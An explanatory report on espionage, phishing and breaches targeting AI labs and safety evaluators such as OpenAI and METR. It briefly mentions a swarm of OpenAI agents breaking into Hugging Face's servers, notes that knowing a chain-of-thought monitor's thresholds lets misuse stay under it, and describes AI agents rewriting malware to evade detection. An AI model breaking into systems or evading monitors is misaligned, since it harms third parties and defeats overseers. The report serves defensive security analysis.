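On 19 October Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, refused Alfozan bail. Tse found a "significant" risk that he would not return to court, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover the whole bond. Tse asked whether it would do so even at $10 million, and said the offer looked like "a blank check". A bond works only if the defendant, or someone he cares about, would lose money if he fled, so one paid by a foreign government would have given him little reason to stay.

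RIA Novosti's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026) reported on 7 November, citing CNBC, that Alfozan had pleaded not guilty. Later that month Rizk filed a motion asking the court to reconsider bail, in which he said prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working as an unregistered agent for Saudi Arabia. This is the defence's account of what prosecutors conceded, and "no new evidence" is narrower than "no evidence". The reported concession is also consistent with the audio files, because a recording that "may" include trade secrets does not establish that anyone stole one.

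Tse granted Alfozan release on 24 November on a $1 million bond, over the prosecutors' objection. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," he said at the hearing. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), Alfozan was to put up $500,000 himself and three long-term friends guaranteed the rest, so this time people close to him would pay if he fled. He also had to wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. The ruling settled only whether he could wait for trial outside jail, not whether he had planted the recorder.

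The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. They argued that his ties to Saudi Arabia, including extensive communications with government officials, gave him as much reason to leave as he had in October. KQED reported that a federal judge was due to hear the request on 3 December. Jury selection is scheduled for 20 January 2027.

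## The 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal forum, and the exposure of safety research

Early in 2023, more than three years before OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room, an outside hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed its latest technology. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024, relying on two anonymous people familiar with the incident. The Star carried the full report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

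### What the intruder reached, and who heard about it

The hacker got into the forum but not the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The forum was still worth reading, because researchers probably reveal more when they discuss their work in writing than in casual conversation. The Times did not report how the hacker got in, so it is unclear whether any staff were deceived.

Executives told employees about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. They also informed the board, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024). They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. OpenAI also did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The executives took the hacker for a private person and knew of no link to another country's government, so they did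 not see a threat to national security.

That was a weak reason for not calling the FBI. A private individual can sell what they steal, and a state's hackers may pose as private individuals. The FBI could have compared the break-in with others it knew about, which a company with only its own logs can't do. In the executives' defence, few people in early 2023 thought of a chatbot company's internal discussions as a national security matter. Even a year later, Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, told the Times that theft of her company's latest technology would "probably not" do society great harm.

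### The dispute over Leopold Aschenbrenner

Some employees took the breach as a sign that China could steal OpenAI's technology too. Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best known of the staff who pressed the company on security. He worked on its superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people.

In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said that after a "major security incident" a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, which made the company's leaders unhappy. By his account, the human resources department gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him it was racist to worry about Chinese Communist Party espionage.

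OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo of The Information reported at the time that the company had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, and that it was unclear what either had leaked.

According to Aschenbrenner, the document he was accused of leaking was a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures needed on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do anything a human brain can. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster and sent the document to three outside researchers for comments. When he asked what in it was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He thought this line was harmless because the company had already announced a four-year plan for superalignment. He also said OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than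 just warning him again, because of the earlier warning over the memo.

OpenAI denies that it fired him over his security concerns. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Times that the company appreciated them and that "this did not lead to his separation". OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on his fuller account, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

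The two versions can be reconciled, since OpenAI may have fired him for sharing the document and also counted the earlier warning against him when it chose the penalty. His account is much more detailed than the company's, but he has a stake in it. Fortune (2025) reported that he later published a widely read manifesto on AI and built a hedge fund on its ideas. If the warning happened as he described, it is hard to defend. He may have gone around his managers, but a board can't oversee a company's security if staff get into trouble for telling it about problems.

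The incident he meant may also not have been the forum breach, though the Times assumed it was. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI fired him just before his "cliff", when an employee's first shares vest, usually a year after joining. If so, and if his cliff was at one year, he joined around April 2023 or later, and an incident weeks after his memo would be too late to be the breach that staff heard about that April. OpenAI's terms may have been unusual, or there may have been a second incident that the company has never described.

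### What a thief could do with safety research

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, treats unpublished results about publicly available models as only slightly sensitive. It considers results and outputs from private models much more sensitive, along with the keys that give access to those models. Its most sensitive category covers labs' technical and business secrets, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents.

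When they release a model, labs usually publish a summary of their tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer. A thief gains little from the summary, but the full records are riskier because a transcript of a model succeeding at a hazardous task may show how to do it. A rival could also use stolen test questions to train a model that passes without being any safer.

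Methods for bypassing a model's safeguards require no chips or engineers to use, so they would help a petty criminal as well as a state. Researchers often publish these methods once the lab has fixed the weakness, but those that still work are dangerous. A thief could also avoid the need for a bypass by stealing an access key to a model whose safeguards are off, which is why METR guards such keys closely.

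Much research on monitoring is public, and should be, since a method for catching misbehaving models is more useful if every lab adopts it. One method is to read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. A spy gains little from knowing that a lab does this, but would gain more from knowing the monitor's settings, because an insider or a fraudulent customer who knew what triggers an alarm could stay just below the threshold. Some labs also hide the chain of thought from users, and a rival that obtained it could train its own model on it.

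Findings about a coming model are mostly useful to competitors and investors. The lab will publish many of them on release day, so a thief has weeks or months to exploit them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of. It also warns them against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because a listener could then infer something when staff decline to answer.

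Of the safety research that could be exposed, details of unfixed ways to bypass safeguards are probably the most dangerous to the public, while a rival lab would learn more from findings about the next model.

### The evaluators who see models early

Labs give some of this material to outsiders who check their work. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June, along with nonpublic information such as how those companies use them. A spy inside METR could learn about four rivals at once, but probably couldn't copy the models, because evaluators can usually test a model without holding its weights.

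METR's published precautions are strict for a small organisation. Staff must log in with FIDO2, the standard behind security keys. A FIDO2 login will not work on a fake site. Only the researchers testing an unreleased model can see what it writes, and they call it by an animal codename even when everyone present knows which model it is. New employees practise handling sensitive questions through mock questioning.

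METR described those controls in February 2026, and the next month attackers stole one of its keys. A researcher had put the key on a personal rented server, in an AI-written application with a flaw that silently turned off the login check. Over three weeks, the attackers used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests use so much computing power and because it wasn't paying the bill.

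METR's internal barriers limited the damage, because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive. METR's rules about approved computers did not help, because the key was not on one of them.

In May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The attackers, who seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models, probed its public systems and tried to phish its staff. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website. The database was supposed to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also held some sensitive output. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had probed the same system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw.

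METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, a conclusion it reached with a security consultant it hired. It has since appointed a security lead and moved its public sites away from its internal systems. As in the Ding case, outsiders provided much of the warning. METR published its account within months, whereas OpenAI never announced the forum breach.

Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models before release, but METR's disclosures are a poor guide to these bodies' security. A government can vet its staff and keep material on classified networks, which few nonprofits can do, but its offices are familiar targets for foreign intelligence services. A lab would have to ask each institute how it stores the material it receives.

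### Known attempts against safety and policy researchers

Few attempts to deceive AI safety or policy researchers are public, and the clearest one targeted policy experts. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), a report by the cybersecurity company Proofpoint, describes how a China-aligned group called TA419 impersonated prominent economists and AI experts in July 2026 to steal logins.

*Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group had tried something similar in February. It posed as a senior Anthropic employee and wrote to an analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. In July it impersonated Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official. It invited experts to join a nonexistent AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. The first messages were friendly, and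 the malware and password-stealing pages came in later ones.

One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who now runs a university centre on technology and democracy. He told Reuters that the email from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off" (*Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, 2026). He checked with others in the field and realised the sender was an impostor.

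Proofpoint said the group had approached fewer than ten people, which suggested "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone". It linked the group to China through its malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, and China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. According to InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the findings, analysts had not confirmed any successful break-in but cautioned that the campaign might be larger than it appeared.

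The other public examples are the phishing of METR's staff, apparently by criminals, and a 2024 campaign against people tied to one American AI organisation. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reported that the campaign targeted fewer than ten people. These examples are too few to show whether spies single out safety researchers, but they suggest that attackers consider a request for feedback on AI a believable way to start a conversation.

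### Secrecy, open habits and staff with concerns

A spy who could pass as an outside researcher might have obtained safety research just by asking, because researchers in this field do send drafts to people outside their organisations. Aschenbrenner said that sharing safety ideas this way was "totally normal" at OpenAI when he did it. Openness inside the company was also a risk, because one intruder could read what employees had written for each other. Compartmentalisation would have left less for the intruder to find.

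The dispute over secrecy became public in October 2026, after OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared information with an external AI safety group (Washenko, 2026, *OpenAI fires three employees who allegedly shared info*). According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

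Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was the way he communicated with METR. The company had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation and said talking to METR was his job.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that safety staff are the first to see new risks and need outside experts to work out what to do about them. They wrote that if conduct considered normal a month earlier could now get people fired, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded with a memo to staff and a public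 statement.

The three have an obvious grievance, and the only evidence they offer that colleagues are now afraid is their own testimony. But OpenAI has not said publicly what they shared, so outsiders can't tell whether its policies were as clear as it claims. Their case resembles Aschenbrenner's in that he and Balesni both say they removed sensitive details before sharing material, and OpenAI apparently decided afterwards that this wasn't enough. When staff can't predict such decisions, the conscientious ones will stop sharing even harmless things, but spies won't be deterred, because they mean to break the rules anyway. Enforcement is still useful, since careless staff can also leak secrets, but staff need to know the rules in advance.

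Frightened staff also weaken security, because a company depends on employees to admit that they answered a suspicious email or said too much at dinner. METR keeps a log of slips and near misses, and praises people who handle confidential material carefully. If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for taking a security problem to the board, colleagues who noticed other weaknesses had a reason to keep quiet. The day after his interview came out, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger whistleblower protection and said that many of them feared retaliation.

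Labs could reduce the conflict by deciding beforehand what staff may share and with whom. METR labels its documents and chat channels with one of six confidentiality levels, gives staff standard answers to sensitive questions, and still publishes much of its methodology. This would be harder at a lab, which is much larger and where safety findings may also help build better models, but a lab could still name the outside researchers its staff may consult and mark what they may send. Aschenbrenner and Korbak could then have checked before they shared anything.

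## Phishing of OpenAI staff in 2024, and what has stopped such attacks

Phishing means deceiving people by message, usually to steal a login or plant malware. It is called spear phishing when the sender has picked out particular people. In May 2024, a hacking group known as SweetSpecter emailed malware to fewer than ten people tied to one American AI organisation. OpenAI disclosed that October that the group had targeted its employees. The attempt failed, at least on the company's own email.

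### A request for help with ChatGPT

The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who had run into errors. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) reports that the email asked the recipient to answer questions in an attached file or forward them to the relevant technical staff. The pretext was clever because people who work on a famous product often hear from confused strangers, and a helpful employee who couldn't answer might have passed the file to a colleague with better access.

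Anyone who opened the file would have seen a list of ChatGPT error messages while a program called SugarGh0st installed itself in the background. According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), the malware would have let the group run commands on the computer, take screenshots and copy its data. It could also record keystrokes. On a researcher's laptop, the malware would expose nearly everything they read and write, including unpublished safety research.

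OpenAI says its existing security controls kept the emails from reaching staff's corporate accounts. This was not a very hard test, because researchers had published an analysis of the SugarGh0st malware six months earlier. Proofpoint (2024) found that one of the files in the attack was nearly identical to the published samples.

OpenAI learned of the campaign when an unnamed outside source reported seeing the emails go to both work and personal addresses. The company has not said separately what happened to the emails sent to personal addresses, which its own filters do not cover. Personal email providers also block a lot of malware, but an employee who opened the file on a home computer might never have told anyone.

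The link to China is plausible but fairly thin, and the evidence points more to Chinese-speaking hackers than to the Chinese state. Researchers at Cisco had found signs that SugarGh0st's operators spoke Chinese, and Proofpoint saw the same signs in the group's earlier campaigns but had no further evidence. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older program whose code has been public since 2008, so its origins prove little. OpenAI called the group "a suspected China-based adversary", relying on an outside assessment.

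Proofpoint thought the attackers probably wanted non-public information about generative AI, which fits the group's choice of targets. Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report on 8 May about American plans to limit China's access to the technology. But it first saw the malware files the same day, so the news report is very unlikely to have prompted the attack.

### Hijacked accounts on X

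Attackers had more success with social media. Scammers took over the X account of Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, in June 2023, according to Firstpost's *Crypto scammers hack OpenAI’s account on X* (2024). They later got into the chief scientist's account. In September 2024, scammers used an official company account to advertise a fake "$OPENAI" token and link to a copy of OpenAI's website. Morse (2024), in *OpenAI’s X account pushed a fake token as crypto scams soar*, reports that the posts stayed up for at least an hour. That same day, OpenAI reportedly warned employees that hackers were after their social media accounts.

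It is unclear how the scammers got in. They seem to have wanted money from the accounts' followers, and there is no sign that they looked for company secrets. A spy could use the same access to read private messages or write to colleagues as an executive they trust. Because the accounts belong to the employees, a lab can recommend good security for them but can't easily enforce it.

### The same trick at Twilio and Cloudflare

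In the summer of 2022, attackers sent very similar text messages to staff at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Twilio sells a service that businesses use to send texts and make calls, and Cloudflare protects websites and company networks. The messages linked to copies of the companies' login pages.

Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) says the attackers sent hundreds of text messages to current and former employees in mid-July. The messages typically claimed that the employee's password had expired or their schedule had changed. Some employees entered their passwords, and the attackers used them to reach internal tools and the accounts of 209 customers. They also added their own devices to 93 accounts on Authy, Twilio's app for generating login codes. Twilio discovered the intrusion on 4 August and last saw the attackers on 9 August.

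At least 76 Cloudflare employees got the messages in less than a minute on 20 July. Some of their relatives got them too. Three employees entered their passwords. Cloudflare (2022) reports that the attackers tried to log in with these passwords but failed because each login also required a security key, a small physical device the company gives every employee.

The comparison between Cloudflare and Twilio is close to a natural experiment, but the companies differed in response speed as well as in their keys. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts within a minute or so, the company had blocked the fake site on its own devices two minutes later, and the site was offline within 40 minutes. Twilio took about three weeks to notice. But speed doesn't explain why the three stolen passwords failed to get the attackers into Cloudflare. Its logs recorded the attackers entering correct passwords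 and being stopped by the security key requirement. Without that requirement, they would probably have had at least a few minutes inside.

Both companies called the attack sophisticated. But researchers at the security firm Group-IB, who studied the wider campaign that hit many other firms, wrote of its "low-skill methods", according to Krebs on Security.

### Why a code can be relayed and a key's reply cannot

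Many companies require a one-time code after the password, usually a few digits that arrive by text or appear in an app and soon expire. The code protects an employee whose password has leaked, but it fails against a fake login page that an attacker is monitoring. When the employee types a password into the fake page, the attacker immediately enters it on the real one. The real page then prompts for a code, so the fake page does the same, and the attacker enters the employee's code before it expires. The real site can't detect this, because a correct code shows only that someone had it a moment ago, not where the employee typed it.

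When an employee registers a security key with the real site, the key creates a pair of mathematically linked numbers, keeps one secret inside the device and gives the other to the site. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge, and the browser passes it to the key along with the address of the page the employee is actually on. The key signs a reply with its secret number, and the site checks the signature with the matching one.

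When an attacker forwards the real site's challenge through a fake page, the browser gives the key the fake page's address. The key holds no secret for that address, so it can't produce a reply that the real site would accept. This protects even an employee who is completely fooled, since there is nothing for them to read out or type. The protection disappears if the company still accepts a texted code from anyone who says they left their key at home, because an attacker can make the same claim.

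Twilio gave security keys to all its employees after the attack. Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing attacks since it introduced the keys. That is impressive for a company as large and heavily targeted as Google. But the claim covers only attacks the companies noticed, and Cloudflare sells related products. The claim also doesn't cover insiders such as Ding, who did not have to steal anyone's login.

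### Does training help?

Most large companies also try to teach staff to recognise phishing. A common method is to send them simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Two large randomised trials suggest that this achieves very little.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system that ran eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing in 2023. The hospital system randomly divided staff into five groups. When they clicked a link, four groups saw different kinds of training page, while a control group saw only an error message.

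On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. The wording of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2 percent of staff clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but nearly 31 percent clicked on one about holiday policy. The hospital system's required annual security course had no detectable effect, since people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

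Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that training made employees more susceptible to phishing. In their 15-month trial, 14,733 employees of a large company each received eight simulated phishing emails. The company showed a training page to half of those who fell for one and nothing to the rest. The half assigned to training took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half.

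One reason for these results is that few staff read the training. In the hospital trial, more than half of visits to the training lasted less than ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of the sessions. The method also teaches only the people who click, typically about a tenth of staff in any round. But 56 percent of the hospital system's staff clicked at least once over the eight months, so many had no lesson before they needed one.

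Training may also make people overconfident. In a survey after the company trial, 43 percent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this is weak evidence at best.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examines records of 17 phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next about 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. Much of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so the study can't separate the effect of the page from the effect of the click. Pages that explained clearly how to report a suspicious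 email largely removed the increase.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more encouraging result, a 52 percent fall in susceptibility to phishing within six to eight months at an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. That figure appears to compare the workforce with itself at an earlier date, so a few easier emails could produce a drop of that size. A more useful finding for fast-growing labs is that new employees were less than a tenth of the workforce at times of hiring but accounted for about a quarter of the successful phishing.

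Interactive lessons also look better than pages of advice. In the hospital trial, staff who had finished an interactive lesson were about 19 percent less likely to fail later tests. They may be more careful people, although staff who finished a page of ordinary advice showed no such improvement. According to Ho and colleagues' summary, a smaller follow-up by Lain's team, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found that training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning of consequences for failing again. If so, companies could get most of the benefit from a short reminder.

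### Warnings and staff reports

Warnings on the simulated phishing emails did much better in the company trial. A short warning at the top of the email cut clicks by almost two-thirds, and a longer one that gave reasons worked about equally well. The real effect is probably smaller, because the company put these warnings only on its test emails, and staff may have learned that a warning meant a test.

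The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. About a tenth of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and at least 30 percent within half an hour. About two-thirds of the reports were correct. Software sorted most of them, which left the IT department only one or two a day to handle by hand. In the last five months of the trial, staff reports identified 252 large phishing campaigns by real attackers.

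Reporting is less reliable against a campaign like SweetSpecter's. Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker emailed 100 people at a company, between 8 and 25 would report it. With fewer than ten recipients, a lab could expect one or two reports and might get none, so each recipient's willingness to report matters a great deal. Cloudflare says that more than 90 percent of reports to its security team turn out to be harmless, and that it never discourages staff from sending too many. It did not reprimand the three employees who gave away their passwords.

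### Phishing written by AI

Good spear phishing used to take time, because somebody had to research each target. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that work an AI model could do. The researchers divided 101 volunteers, recruited mainly through universities, into four groups.

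| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each person and found accurate, useful information in 88 percent of cases. The researchers needed about 34 minutes per target to do this by hand, and the tool cost about four cents an email.

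The click rate among a lab's staff would probably be lower than half, because the study's volunteers had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field. The study also counted clicks, and someone who clicks a link may not go on to give up a password. The AI's tie with the human experts is less impressive because the experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. In a later test by Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, AI-written emails tricked 11 percent of 108 older volunteers.

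In a much larger experiment, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues tested AI-written emails on about 7,700 people. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), these were employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and the researchers started with only their email addresses. The personalised emails drew nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three cents each, Phishing Tackle reports.

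Real attackers often use little personal detail. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written emails based on social media posts with 3,937 real emails classed as spear phishing. AI models acting as judges scored the AI-written emails at 75 to 92 percent for personalisation and the real ones at 8.6 percent. Attackers could therefore personalise their emails much more, and doing so now takes little effort.

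Attackers can easily write convincing emails to AI researchers, because researchers publish under their own names, list their co-authors and announce their projects. One sample email in the 2024 study, addressed to a researcher who worked on the study, mentioned that researcher's recent paper on phishing and proposed a collaboration. The hackers who impersonated Lynne Parker in 2026 used much the same approach.

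BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin institute involved in the university experiment, recommends making it harder to connect pieces of personal information online. Few researchers will want to do that, because their careers depend on being easy to find. BIFOLD also advises assuming that some accounts will be compromised and limiting what an attacker can do with one, which is more practical for a lab.

AI can also help defenders. In the 2024 study, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and raised no false alarms. But it judged only 18 legitimate emails, too few to show how much real mail it would block at a busy company.

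### State hackers automate the work

When OpenAI investigated SweetSpecter in 2024, it found that the group had asked ChatGPT about software flaws, subjects that would interest government employees, and attachment names that would get past filters. OpenAI concluded that the answers gave the hackers nothing they could not have found elsewhere.

Two years later, AI was doing much more of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacking group that used Claude throughout its operations. Anthropic links the group to Russian state espionage. The group's AI workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. If security software detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The human operators stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions.

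Anthropic identified more than 20 targeted organisations, including ministries, embassies, think tanks and arms companies, mainly in Ukraine and Europe, but named no AI lab among them. Anthropic is the main source for this account, which describes misuse of its own product. If the account is right, filters that look for known malware will catch less than they used to. OpenAI's controls stopped malware that researchers had already analysed, but a group working this way would have sent malware that nobody had seen.

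### What security keys do not stop

Security keys protect logins, but SweetSpecter sent malware instead of trying to steal them. Malware can use an employee's computer after the employee has logged in with a key. To defend against it, a lab needs email filters, software that blocks unfamiliar programs, and limits on what any one computer can reach. The fake Cloudflare page was also designed to install remote-control software after a victim entered their details. None of Cloudflare's staff reached that step, and the company says its security software would have blocked the installation. Attackers can also plant malware by posing as recruiters or hacking suppliers.

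Attackers can also get into an account by stealing a token, a string of characters that a website gives an employee's browser at login so that they don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without a password or a key. Anthropic reports that criminals who had broken into a software company collected more than 2,100 sets of these tokens, from over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Companies can reduce the damage by making tokens expire sooner, and Twilio began renewing some of its tokens more often after the 2022 attack.

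The Russian group obtained tokens through device-code phishing, which sends the victim to a genuine login page. Some services let people connect a device that lacks a proper keyboard, such as a television, by entering a short code on their phone or computer. The attacker requests a code and tricks the victim into entering it, which approves the attacker's device. A security key does not help because the page is real. The group's email-stealing platform, which relied partly on this method, took mail from at least eight organisations. A company can switch off this kind of login for staff who don't need it.

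Phoning the help desk may be the easiest way for an attacker to get around a key. Employees lose their keys, so every company needs a way to let them back in. A caller who convinces the help desk that they are a locked-out employee can get the login reset without the key. Attackers reportedly did this to the casino company MGM Resorts in 2023, in a breach whose cost Heiding and colleagues put at $100 million.

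In June 2022, a few weeks before the text messages, a caller persuaded a Twilio employee to give up their login details. The caller saw some customers' contact information before Twilio shut off the access within 12 hours. A security key would probably have stopped that caller, because a password alone would not have been enough to log in, but a key would not have stopped a call to the help desk.

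Help desks often check a caller's identity by asking about their job or their manager, and much of that is public for a well-known researcher. Software can also now imitate voices. A lab could replace security keys only in person, or have a manager confirm the request by calling the employee on a number already on file. It could also give everyone two keys on their first day, so that losing one seldom requires a call to the help desk.

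## Xu Yanjun and GE Aviation: how an intelligence officer recruited engineers

Recruiting an employee as a spy usually takes months of friendly contact. One of the fullest public records of how a state does this comes from the case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) who spent years trying to get technology out of Western aviation companies through their engineers. Belgian police arrested him in 2018, and he became the first Chinese intelligence officer extradited to the United States for trial.

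The case is so well documented because Xu kept many records of his work on an iPhone that backed up to an online account. The FBI searched the account under a warrant and found his pay stubs, a diary and a recording of a four-hour meeting in which he explained his methods to Chinese engineers.

### From a LinkedIn request to a lecture in Nanjing

Xu was a deputy division director in Jiangsu province, responsible for procuring foreign aviation technology. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion rejecting his appeal, *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), he and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to lecture in China between 2013 and 2018. Before a visit, Chinese specialists told Xu what technology they wanted. The specialists met the visitor during the trip, then assessed how useful the information was and decided what to ask for next.

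James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, testified that all intelligence services recruit through the same steps, known as the recruitment cycle. The first step is to find someone with access. In the recorded meeting, Xu said that to obtain aircraft technology he would look for people at Boeing or Lockheed Martin, then find out what each of them worked on. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu gave the names of at least nine possible recruits to Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, who sent him background reports on them. A jury convicted Ji in 2022.

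In March 2017, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati accepted a LinkedIn request from Chen Feng, who said he worked at a university in Nanjing. The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) calls the engineer Hua to protect his identity. Hua helped design the casings around jet engine fan blades, which GE makes from light carbon composites instead of metal. Within days, Chen invited him to give a talk.

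Hua had grown up poor in a Chinese village and had once hoped to become a professor. He said he "felt honored" by the invitation, which also came with a free trip home. He knew GE would refuse permission, so he never asked. He warned Chen that he could speak only in general terms. But to help with his slides, he copied five GE training files to his personal laptop. The files were export-controlled, so nobody could send them abroad without a licence.

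In Nanjing, Chen introduced Hua to Xu, who went by "Qu Hui", claimed to be from a provincial science association, and gave him a box of tea. When a student at the talk asked about the structure of a material on one slide, Hua said that this was GE's proprietary information. But when the projector had problems, he let a university employee plug a USB drive into his laptop while all five GE files were on it, according to WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*. It is unclear whether anyone copied the files, and GE called the impact "minimal". Afterward, Chen gave Hua $3,500 in cash for his travel and the talk.

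Most engineers would have seen little wrong with this visit. The questions were the kind that students ask, and the fee was not suspiciously large. James Gaylord, a retired FBI agent, interviewed many scientists and engineers whom Chinese hosts had courted in this way. Some told him that their companies had approved everything in the talk, but students crowded around afterwards and kept pressing for more. After refusing enough times, the speakers began to answer "around the edges".

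Besides talking to his targets, Xu worked with MSS colleagues to hack or copy visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while the visitors were at dinner. At a French engine maker's plant in China, an employee working for Xu planted malware on a visiting colleague's laptop. A company can make the hotel-room tactic nearly worthless by lending travellers a laptop with nothing sensitive on it. Hua would not have used one, though, because he hid the purpose of his trip and took his own machine.

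Xu took the last step in the cycle, asking for company secrets, only after Hua had begun working for the FBI, so nobody can know whether Hua would have agreed. Hua had already broken GE's rules, but he had also refused to answer the one question he recognised as going too far.

### How the FBI and GE turned the approach around

The FBI has never said how it learned of the trip. On 1 November 2017, GE's IT staff collected laptops and disks from Hua's group for what they described as a security review. GE security officers then questioned Hua, and two FBI agents joined them. He said he had gone to China only to see friends and family. When an agent confronted him with evidence of the Nanjing visit, he gradually told the truth. Lying to the agents was a crime, and the copied files could have brought further charges. The FBI offered not to recommend prosecution if he cooperated, and he agreed.

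The Justice Department says the FBI took over the correspondence and posed as the engineer, but an agent told the Times that Hua wrote the messages himself so that they would sound authentic, with FBI linguists advising. In January 2018 he told Xu that he had heard rumours of layoffs and was collecting as much information as he could. Xu asked for specifications and design details for the fan casing.

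Hua sent a two-page document with a convincing title and a label warning that the contents were proprietary. GE had altered the document so that it contained nothing of real value. The label did not deter Xu, who replied with a list of further technical requests. It must have helped prosecutors, since it made it harder for Xu to argue that he had wanted only an academic exchange.

In February Xu asked for a copy of the file directory on Hua's work laptop. A directory contains only file names, but it shows an intelligence officer what an employee can access and which files to request. GE removed anything sensitive before Hua sent it. Xu called the list "pretty good stuff" and asked Hua to bring the files to a meeting in Europe.

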